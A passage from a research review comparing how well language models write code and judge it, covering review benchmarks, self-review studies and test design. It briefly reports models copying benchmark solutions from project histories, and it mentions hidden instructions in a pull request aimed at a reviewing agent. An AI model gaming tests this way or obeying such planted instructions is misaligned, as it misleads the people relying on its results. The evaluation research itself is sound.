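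*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of agreement between writing and judging. It measures the correlation, over many candidate answers, between the probability that a model gives an answer and the probability that it says "yes" when asked whether that answer is right. Training small models to rank answers the same way in both tasks raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average. But this training can make a model worse at writing answers. When Gemma-2-2B was trained this way on synonyms, it almost completely lost the ability to rank the right words near the top of its own answers.

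This kind of correlation can also be low when a model is consistent. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked to name one will generate "helium" far more often. Its low probability of generating "oganesson" doesn't mean it would judge that answer incorrect.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a correction for this. Let *v* be the probability that a model assigns to an answer being right. Suppose that, when asked for a right answer, the model gives this one with probability *c* if it takes it to be right and never gives it otherwise. The overall probability of the answer is then *vc*. Now ask for a wrong answer, and let *d* be the probability of giving this one if the model takes it to be wrong. The overall probability is (1 − *v*)*d*. Dividing the first by the second gives

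$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}} = \frac{v}{1-v} \times \frac{c}{d}.$$

If *c* and *d* both mainly reflect how common the answer is, they roughly cancel, leaving the odds that the model should assign when judging. Suppose *v* is 0.9 for both gases, and *c* and *d* are both 0.4 for helium and both 0.001 for oganesson. The model is then 400 times as likely to say "helium" as "oganesson", but the ratio is 9 for both gases.

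The researchers tested the correction on programs for HumanEval, using Gemma-4-31B. The correlation between writing and judging rose only from 0.34 to 0.39. A second correction, which takes less compute and uses the probability of the program without any question, lowered it to 0.22. But on a test of following instructions, the second correction raised another model's correlation from 0.16 to 0.44. How common an answer is therefore seems to explain much less of the gap between the two abilities in code than in following instructions, even though the researchers had given the correct programs unusual upper-case variable names to make them less likely.

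Training Gemma-4-31B with the correction raised the correlation on new HumanEval problems to 0.76, which shows that training can narrow the gap in code. But the correlation concerns the probabilities of existing programs, and the researchers didn't test whether the model wrote better programs afterwards.

Short reasoning probably explains more of the gap than wording does. Crupi and colleagues found that prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't improve their verdicts on code, which is why *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* used a simple prompt. But reasoning does help models trained to do it at length. In the study of CodeHacker, thinking helped DeepSeek V3.2 much more at breaking programs than at solving problems. If this holds more widely, longer reasoning will narrow the gap.

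Even then, the two tasks would still differ in difficulty. The faulty programs in REFUTE and TestSuiteBench were unusually close to being correct, so a model equally good at writing and judging code could still score lower on judging in either benchmark.

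## What happens in code review on real repositories?

In 2026 the best review agent caught about 72% of the known bugs in a large set of open-source pull requests. The best results on that year's other benchmarks ranged from about a fifth to a third. Most of the difference comes from which models the researchers tested, what the models had to search, and which findings the researchers counted.

### How a review differs from a verdict

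Suppose a project uses Program A from the first section, and a pull request changes `same_length` to return the first two strings of equal length, or `None` if no two have the same length. The new function matches its description. But another file contains the line `if same_length(names) == True:`, which used to work and whose condition is now always false. A reviewer can't see this from the changed lines and has to find the other file. The reviewer often also has to guess what the project needs, because no problem statement lists the requirements.

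A review is also a list of comments instead of a single verdict. A change can contain several faults, and nobody knows how many. Researchers therefore usually start from a bug that people found and fixed, and check whether any comment describes it. Recall is the share of these known bugs that the reviewer reports, much like a judge's true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs it rejects. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a known bug.

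False alarms waste developers' time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and that a reviewer catches 80 of them but also objects to 20% of the other 900. Developers would receive 260 objections, 180 of them mistaken, and might soon stop reading them. If every change in a test contains a known bug, the test can't measure how often a reviewer objects to sound changes.

### How many known bugs do agents catch?

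*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people reported the other half afterwards. To find the pull request that caused a bug reported after merging, the researchers traced the lines altered by the fix back to the change that had last touched them, then used a model to screen out wrong matches. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and found that 37 were valid.

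Each agent could explore the repository as it stood at the time, and ranked its comments by severity. Three models then voted on whether a comment described the known bug, and their decisions agreed closely with human labels on 40 samples (a kappa of 0.89). Here is how often the known bug was among an agent's top five comments, and how often it was the first:

| Model | Found before merging, top five | Found later, top five | Found before merging, first comment | Found later, first comment | Comments per review |
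|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 36.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 43.5% | 29.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | 47.8% | 30.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 43.5% | 30.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 38.4% | 21.4% | 3.1 |

Over both halves, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. But Opus 5 also wrote more than twice as many comments as the other models. On first comments alone, its lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 10–18 percentage points to 3–4. Similarly, when GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to be more comprehensive, it wrote about one and a half times as many comments and caught 5–6 percentage points more of the bugs. The researchers didn't measure how many of the extra comments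 were wrong.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually looked in the right file. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Some accepted what the author said about the change. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described it as correct in both a code comment and the pull request description.

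Missing context was a problem too. Other things being equal, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5% on these tasks. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, but this difference accounted for just a fifth of the drop. The models may also have done worse because they had never seen these repositories in training.

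The results in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) look much worse. The researchers traced real bugs reported in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix software issues, to the pull requests that introduced them. On 174 such pull requests from 11 Python repositories, the best two systems caught about a third of the known bugs, and the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist caught 8.1%.

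GPT-5-mini was tested on both benchmarks, which helps to explain the difference in scores. It caught 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 after revising its own reviews, and 33.4% of the later-found bugs in CRBugBench. The later-found bugs are the fairer half of CRBugBench to compare, because the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 were also found after merging. The match is partly luck, since GPT-5-mini saw only the changed lines in one benchmark and could explore the repository in the other, but it suggests that the later-found bugs in CRBugBench aren't much easier than those in CR-Bench-v2. The higher scores on CRBugBench come mostly from newer models and from including bugs that a human reviewer had already spotted.

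Scoring matters less in code review on real repositories. CR-Bench-v2 counts a bug as caught if any comment describes it, so writing more comments could raise a reviewer's score, but allowing GPT-5-mini ten comments instead of five in CRBugBench raises its score by only 0.4 points. Scores can also depend on which model matches comments to bugs. Pereira and colleagues used three models for this, which produced the same ranking of reviewers but different scores.

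### Do agents avoid bugs in their own changes?

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can catch the bugs in a change it writes before anyone else sees them. The researchers built Foresight-SWE from 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced. They give an agent only the task from the first pull request, then run the tests for that task and, separately, the tests from the later fix.

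One task was to change the order of steps when a Python library builds a class. Users often supplied a generator, an object whose values a program can read only once. In the new order, the library read it twice and found nothing the second time. All 11 models made this mistake, though the fix took one line.

On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the later bug only 14.8% of the time. When five of them received a description of the bug, they fixed it 91.2% of the time on average, so they had mostly failed to recognize that something needed fixing.

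These scores don't show that agents are more careless than people. The benchmark includes a pair only if the original developer's version fails the tests from the later fix, so the original developers would score zero. It also doesn't count new bugs that an agent introduces.

In the basic test, nobody asked the agents to look for bugs. Patel and colleagues tried two ways of doing so with three models. One was to add a request to consider edge cases to the original prompt, and the other was to have the agent review and repair its finished change:

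| Model | Setting | Task completed | Task completed and later bug avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Basic prompt | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Consider edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Basic prompt | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Consider edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Basic prompt | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| | Consider edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
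| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Self-review helped Opus the most. It avoided the later bug in 52% of the tasks it completed, up from 32%. But it completed fewer tasks, because some of its repairs broke working code. Sol's completion rate fell by almost 15 points for the same reason. When an agent acts on its own false alarm, the result is a broken change instead of an unnecessary comment.

### Is an unmatched finding a false alarm?

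If a reviewer reports something that isn't on the list of known bugs, the report may be wrong, or it may describe a real bug that nobody had noticed. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens. They took 20 repositories as they stood on January 1, 2025, and listed 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the repositories for bugs. This is harder than reviewing a pull request, because the agents have no recent change to focus on.

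An agent that searched a whole repository in one session found fewer than 1% of the bugs, so the researchers divided the files into small groups and ran a separate session on each. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8% of the bugs at high reasoning effort, the best recall in the study. The best precision was 8.1%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. More reasoning effort and stronger models mostly produced more findings, with little change in precision.

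Most of the findings were real bugs, even though the precision, which counts only matches to known bugs, was 8%. The researchers had a panel of models try to demonstrate a sample of the findings by running the code on realistic inputs. The panel confirmed 84% of those that matched no known bug. A person who graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it in 93% of the cases that both could decide. Maintainers also take many years to fix some bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that found exactly the bugs people would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26–47% against the list of known bugs.

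Low precision is still somewhat informative. Three of the four models with the lowest precision also had the smallest shares of confirmed findings, 64–73% compared with 89–95% for the others.

A real bug may also not be worth a maintainer's time. The researchers estimate that within ten years, maintainers would fix only 21–27% of the problems the agents reported. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while code that failed to handle some supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 8,285 problems at high effort. Spending five minutes on each would take about 690 hours, most of it on reports that lead to no fix.

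Comments on pull requests are just as hard to classify. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) compared models' comments with those of human reviewers. A judge marked each comment as confirmed if a person had raised the same issue, plausible if accurate but not raised by anyone, and fabricated if it was factually wrong or referred to code that wasn't there. Depending on the model, 19–42% of comments were fabricated. Pereira and colleagues instead asked whether comments were useful. They found that 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were, although it missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. But usefulness is partly a matter of opinion. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

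An unmatched finding therefore shouldn't count as a false alarm until someone checks it. Checking a sample of findings lets a benchmark report both the share that are true and the share that developers would act on.

### Do the best coders make the best reviewers?

In *SWE-PRBench*, eight models reviewed 100 pull requests and, seeing little more than the changed lines, found 21–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Kumar writes that a model can do well on SWE-bench and still be an unreliable code reviewer, and that scores for generating code don't predict skill at evaluating it. The second claim is much stronger, and the data can't support it, because the study includes no SWE-bench scores for these models and so can't show whether the better coders were better reviewers. Even if every model reviews poorly, review scores could still be correlated with coding scores.

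The review scores may also be too low. The prompts contained only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens and omitted entire files that didn't fit. The average pull request in the full dataset adds 218 lines and removes 63, which would probably fill such a prompt. Some models may not have received the code that people commented on. This could also explain why scores fell when Kumar added surrounding code to the prompts, although Kumar attributes the fall to models paying less attention to the changed lines.

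Better evidence comes from models that took several of the 2026 benchmarks. The table shows how many tasks they completed in Foresight-SWE with the basic prompt, how many bugs they caught in CRBugBench with five comments allowed, and how many bugs they found in PROBE:

| Model | Tasks completed (Foresight-SWE) | Bugs caught in review (CRBugBench) | Bugs found in repositories (PROBE) |
|---|---|---|---|
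| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 71.9% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.5% | | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 55.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 7.9% |

The models rank in a similar order for code review and for completing tasks. The only differences are that Opus 5 overtakes Sol in CRBugBench, and Luna and Sonnet 5, which are almost level, swap places in PROBE. This fits the earlier finding that better solvers are usually better judges.

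But the agreement is fragile, because small changes to a test can reverse a ranking of only four or five models. If reviewers in CRBugBench can make only one comment, Opus 5 still leads with 42.3%, but Sonnet 5 is second with 39.2%, and Sol and Luna are almost level at about 37%. The weakest of the four at completing tasks then beats the strongest. The PROBE figures above are for medium reasoning effort, except for GLM-5.3 Flash, which ran at high effort. At its highest setting, Luna found 17.3% of the bugs, more than Sol did at medium. The agents also ran in different software in each study.

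Kumar's weaker claim holds up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.4% of the tasks in one benchmark but missed about half of the bugs in another. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the second benchmark, and the bugs were found only later, so whether the model is unreliable depends on what it is compared with.

### Judging patches without running them

Some researchers report much higher accuracy on the narrower task of deciding, without running a patch, whether it fixes a known issue. In these studies, the judge usually has help that a code reviewer doesn't have.

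In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 predict whether two patches for the same issue would pass and fail the same tests. The model could read the repository but not run its code. One pair of patches dealt with two-digit years in the web framework Django. The first patch called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`, which would work with Python's built-in `format`. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes. The model missed this when it reasoned freely. It found the problem when a prompt template required it to state what each patch does, trace each test and give evidence for its conclusion. On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%.

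The study's best result is 93.0% accuracy on 200 patches written by an AI agent, half of them correct. The model had the correct reference patch, the test code and the full repository. The reference patch probably accounts for much of this accuracy. A program that only measured how closely each patch's text matched the reference reached 73%, although the researchers chose its cutoff on the same 200 patches. Opus 4.5 scored 86.0% when given only the issue and the two patches.

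Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a small judge for the same purpose. (This is a different team from the one that built MR-GSM8K.) It receives the issue, the reference patch and a candidate patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. Separate agents search the repository for the answers, and the judge then gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured its AUC, the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%:

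| Judge | Python issues | Issues in several languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 59.5% |
| GLM-5 | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4% | 58.5% |

The four general-purpose models also had the reference patch, but they couldn't search the repository and could answer only 0 or 1. With only two possible answers, AUC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A judge that gives finer scores can often get a higher AUC, so part of Dockerless's advantage may come from the scoring. Dockerless scored 78.3% on the Python issues without any questions, so most of its lead over the other models there didn't come from searching the repository.

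A judge that needs a reference patch can still be used for training, because developers have already fixed the issues in the training data. When Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to reward a coding model, the model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% when the reward came from test results. But a reviewer of a new pull request has no reference patch, so these results are little evidence of how well a model would review new changes.

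### Can agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers for most changes. People review code to find defects, keep its style consistent, share knowledge and stay aware of what colleagues are doing, and Monperrus holds that agents can now do all of this faster and at lower cost. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. When agents write the code, people can't keep up with the volume and start to approve changes that merely look right. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. An agent's approval would be enough for ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring.

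The main evidence for the agents' ability is that SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores measure how well agents write fixes, so they support a conclusion about reviewing only if skill at writing carries over to it. Most of the evidence about review comes from studies published in 2022 and 2023.

CRBugBench, which appeared four months later, supports part of the argument. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, for about three dollars per review. It also missed 20.4% of the bugs that those reviewers had caught. Yang and colleagues calculate that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, Opus 5 alone 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. But they took half the benchmark's bugs from human reviews, so the 50% reflects that choice rather than human skill. They did find about equal numbers of caught and missed bugs when collecting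 them. To get 82.1%, they assume that people would catch the same bugs if they worked alongside an agent. They cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received a model's review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

Monperrus expects a single agent to miss defects, and proposes that several independent agents review each change and approve it only if they all agree. In CRBugBench, combining reviews by three different models cost about three and a half times as much as using GPT-5.6 Sol alone, and caught only 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs found before merging and 3.8 points more of those found later. One reason may be that models tend to miss the same bugs. In PROBE, other models found 87% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it never found. Requiring agreement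 also increases false alarms. If each of three agents wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, independently of the others, together they will block about 27%.

Monperrus also discusses the objection that somebody could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request. The Selenium example shows a milder form of this risk, in which an honest but mistaken comment misled every model.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Yang and colleagues would let agents approve changes without a person only if the changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm. Pereira and colleagues also advise against letting agents decide what to merge, though their evidence comes from weaker models that couldn't explore the code. The clearest disagreement is over bug fixes, which Monperrus counts as routine. In CRBugBench, the odds that an agent caught a bug were about half as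 high in a bug fix as in a new feature, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors.

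## How should a test of both abilities be built?

Many studies of writing and judging code are hard to interpret because their two tests differ in more than the skill being tested. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by planning the tests together. Suppose a researcher wants to compare six models on 300 programming-contest problems, with each model both writing programs and judging them. Each of the six steps below prevents a particular false conclusion.

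### Step 1: Use the same new problems for both tests

If the problems in the judging test are harder than those in the writing test, every model will look like a better writer than judge. Using the same 300 problems for both tests prevents this.

The problems should also be newer than the training data of all six models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about tasks in that benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference fix from a short hint, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from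 a later version of the software.

A model that has memorized a solution can write it down without working anything out. Memorization probably helps less when the model judges someone else's program, because it still has to compare that program with the one it memorized. If a test uses old problems, a researcher might therefore conclude that a model is better at writing code than at judging it, when the model had only seen the solutions before.

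Models with tools can also look answers up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two precautions: blocking network access and deleting project history from after the issue. Judges need the same restrictions, since they could use an accepted solution found online as a reference answer.

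### Step 2: Have every model judge every model's programs

Each of the six models attempts each problem eight times, which gives 14,400 programs. All six then judge the same selection of these programs, and nothing in the prompt identifies which model wrote each one.

To see why every combination matters, suppose that models X and Y accept these shares of wrong programs:

| Judge | Wrong programs by X | Wrong programs by Y |
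|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% |
| Y | 40% | 20% |

Both X and Y accept X's wrong programs more often than Y's, by 20 points, because X's mistakes are harder to spot. X is also more lenient than Y toward both models' programs. A researcher who had only the first row would wrongly conclude that X is biased toward its own work.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this design with six models that answer questions about medical images. They kept a fixed set of the models' wrong answers, hid which model had written each one, and had every model judge them all. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to miss, they found that all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would then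 accept between 61% and 85% of comparable answers of its own.

Evidence for self-preference in code is much weaker. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), which used short Python problems, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, a neutral judge, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time on the same pairs. Without the neutral judge, all of Claude's preference above 50% might look like self-preference. The gap of about 12 points between the two judges disappeared when the researchers removed differences in style, so Claude was probably responding to features such as documentation.

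The selection should include models from the same family as well as unrelated ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that built SWEPatchTest) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but not programming. Among models trained further after pretraining, better solvers tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

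If all the programs in a test come from one generator, the test can't distinguish a judge's independence from its skill. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

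The researcher should also keep a fixed pool of programs for testing future judges. Stronger models' mistakes tend to be harder to spot, so if next year's model judged only its own programs, its score could fall even though it had become a better judge. The fixed pool should stay private. The researcher still needs new programs each year to test how well judges catch the mistakes that current models make.

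### Step 3: Check the labels

Contest problems come with tests, but a program that passes them can still be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. One task involved handing a password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests tried only a text password, so they accepted 25 patches that don't convert other kinds of password to text. With the stronger tests, the leading agent dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

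Weak tests penalize judges for noticing faults. Suppose the tests in the imagined study label 500 programs correct, but 100 of these are wrong. Two judges both accept 95% of the 400 programs that really are correct. The first rejects 70 of the 100 mislabeled programs and the second rejects only 10:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Mislabeled programs accepted | Measured true positive rate |
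|---|---|---|---|
| First | 380 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 82% |
| Second | 380 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 94% |

The better judge scores 12 points lower. The same weak tests also raise generators' scores by accepting their faulty programs. A researcher could therefore conclude that models write code better than they judge it, even if they do both equally well.

SWE-bench is vulnerable to this partly because it runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix, and a patch can break something those files don't cover (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025).

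Other tests are too strict. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so they reject a correct solution that uses a different name. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Tests that are too strict lower the writing scores, and they also lower the judging scores by marking a judge wrong when it accepts a correct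 program that they reject.

For contest problems, the researcher can run each program on thousands of extra inputs and compare its outputs with those of several trusted solutions. Programmers should then read the programs on which strong judges disagree with the labels. They should also check a random sample of the other labels, because correcting only the mistakes that judges notice would favor the judges.

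A stronger method is to prove that a program is correct. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and versions of the fixes that a computer can prove meet those specifications. One issue concerned a plot whose edges were cut off. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounds, and each side of the bounds to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by making the plot enormous. To catch specifications that are too weak, *SWE-PROOF* checks that the original faulty code fails them, and that most versions of the fix with one small change also fail.

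Ma and colleagues also had model auditors look for tests that Claude Opus 4.8's patches failed and the reference patches passed. The share of tasks that Claude solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so the auditors overturned nearly a third of the patches that had passed the original tests. Some of those patches may still be acceptable, since two reasonable patches can behave differently when the issue doesn't specify what should happen.

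A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. For the same-length problem, a specification might require True exactly when the list contains strings *a* and *b* of the same length. It's easy to miss that this doesn't require *a* and *b* to be different entries in the list, so a string can be matched with itself. Program B meets this specification, so a computer could prove it "correct", while Program A would fail.

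*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) shows that a successful proof can be weak evidence that a program is correct. The researchers reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that their output had to meet. For those programs, the checker confirmed properties such as that they finish, but not that they solve the problem. The example in the prompt had no such condition either, so the result reflects the method more than the model. In the researchers' own system, every program has to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs in two benchmarks still failed hidden tests.

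The researcher should therefore use tests as well as proofs and investigate every program on which the two disagree. Another limitation of *SWE-PROOF* is that its proofs apply to rewritten versions of the code, which may not match the original exactly. This should matter less in the imagined study, because contest programs are short and their problems are precisely stated.

### Step 4: Balance the programs and track difficulty

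For each problem, judges should see equal numbers of correct and wrong programs from each generator. If only the overall totals were balanced, most of the correct programs could come from one generator and most of the wrong ones from another, and a judge could score well by recognizing the generators' styles. The researcher can pick one passing and one failing attempt at random whenever a generator has both for a problem. Suppose this gives 600 pairs, or 1,200 programs.

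Unless a test has equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, a judge can seem to find faults when it only recognizes hard problems. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had DeepSeek-V3 judge its own programs for problems from the contest site AtCoder. Its accuracy was lowest on problems of medium difficulty and rose again on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can recognize its mistakes on hard problems. But if nearly all its programs for those problems were wrong, it could have been right just by predicting failure. Testing it on equal numbers of correct and wrong programs for the hard problems would show which explanation is right.

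The researcher should also record how many tests each wrong program fails, and report the judges' results on near misses separately. Otherwise, a model might seem to have become a worse judge when the programs have only become harder to judge. If there are too few near misses, a model can write more, as when Yu and colleagues had a model produce patches that pass all the existing tests but are still wrong. The researcher should report results on these deliberate faults separately too, because such faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

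Choosing only problems with both correct and wrong programs has a side effect. Here are two models' results on the 300 problems, assuming that each succeeds half the time on the problems where its results are mixed:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves on every attempt | 200 | 80 |
| Fails on every attempt | 20 | 100 |
| Mixed results | 80 | 120 |
| pass@1 on all 300 problems | 80% | 47% |
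| pass@1 on its own mixed problems | 50% | 50% |

The judging test can use the stronger model's programs for only 80 of the 300 problems, and on these it writes a correct program half the time. Comparing its judging score on these problems with its 80% writing score on all 300 would exaggerate its advantage in writing. But measuring each model's writing only on its own mixed problems, which it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, would hide the difference in writing skill between the two models. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that writing skill is unrelated to judging skill.

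It is better to test every model on the same problems. Suppose that, for 210 of the 300 problems, at least one of the six models wrote both a correct and a wrong program. The researcher should measure every model's code writing on those 210 problems and also report results for all 300. The conclusions about judging then apply only to the 210, which exclude the easiest and hardest problems.

The writing scores should come from new attempts, not the eight used to select the problems. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight attempts, in which case its programs for that problem don't enter the judging test. When it fails at least once, its average success rate on the eight attempts is only 82%.

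### Step 5: Give both tests the same conditions

A model should have the same reasoning effort and token limit when it writes code as when it judges code. If it can run code in one test, it should be able to in the other. Otherwise, a model that can run code only in the writing test could appear to be a poor judge simply because it couldn't check its reasoning that way. Ideally, the researcher runs each test both with and without code execution.

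The researcher should also put equal work into the writing prompt and the judging prompt. They could try five versions of each on a separate set of practice problems and keep the best of each. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on its prompt. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. The prompt changed how strict the model looked, but with either one it could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones.

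If the judges also compare programs in pairs, they should see each pair in both orders, so that a preference for whichever program is shown first isn't mistaken for skill.

Every test also needs several runs. In an earlier experiment, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 pieces of code and text three times under each condition. The table shows the F1 scores for finding the planted errors:

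| Review | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a new session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| In the session that produced the work | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |

In the first run, a new session seemed to help a lot, and Song claimed this in the first version of the paper. In the second run, the new session did worse. Song excluded the third same-session run after finding that 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. Without that run, the averages are 28.6% and 27.1%. The difference isn't statistically significant, so Song withdrew the claim. Researchers should therefore save every model's original output as well as its score.

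A test should record failed runs separately. Song's later study at first counted 14 sessions that had crashed or produced unreadable output as reviews that found no errors. Eight of the 14 were in a single condition, so this could have made that condition look worse at finding errors than it was.

### Step 6: Judge in a new session, with and without solving first

A model that has just written a program may judge it too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench and rate them from 0 to 10. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUC was 0.99, so the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. An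 AUC of 0.99 is far higher than judges of patches have reached in other studies, perhaps because these patches were unusually easy to tell apart, so the drop is more informative than the 0.99 itself. If a test has the model judge its programs in the conversation where it wrote them, the researcher could conclude that the model can't recognize faulty programs when it could have done so in a new conversation.

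Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the effect of the conversation more directly, mostly on mathematics, by putting the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Tsui's "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn, so a fall from 80% to 28% would be a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without training in long reasoning was 64.5%. But most of these errors were planted. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A new session may therefore help much less with a model's real mistakes.

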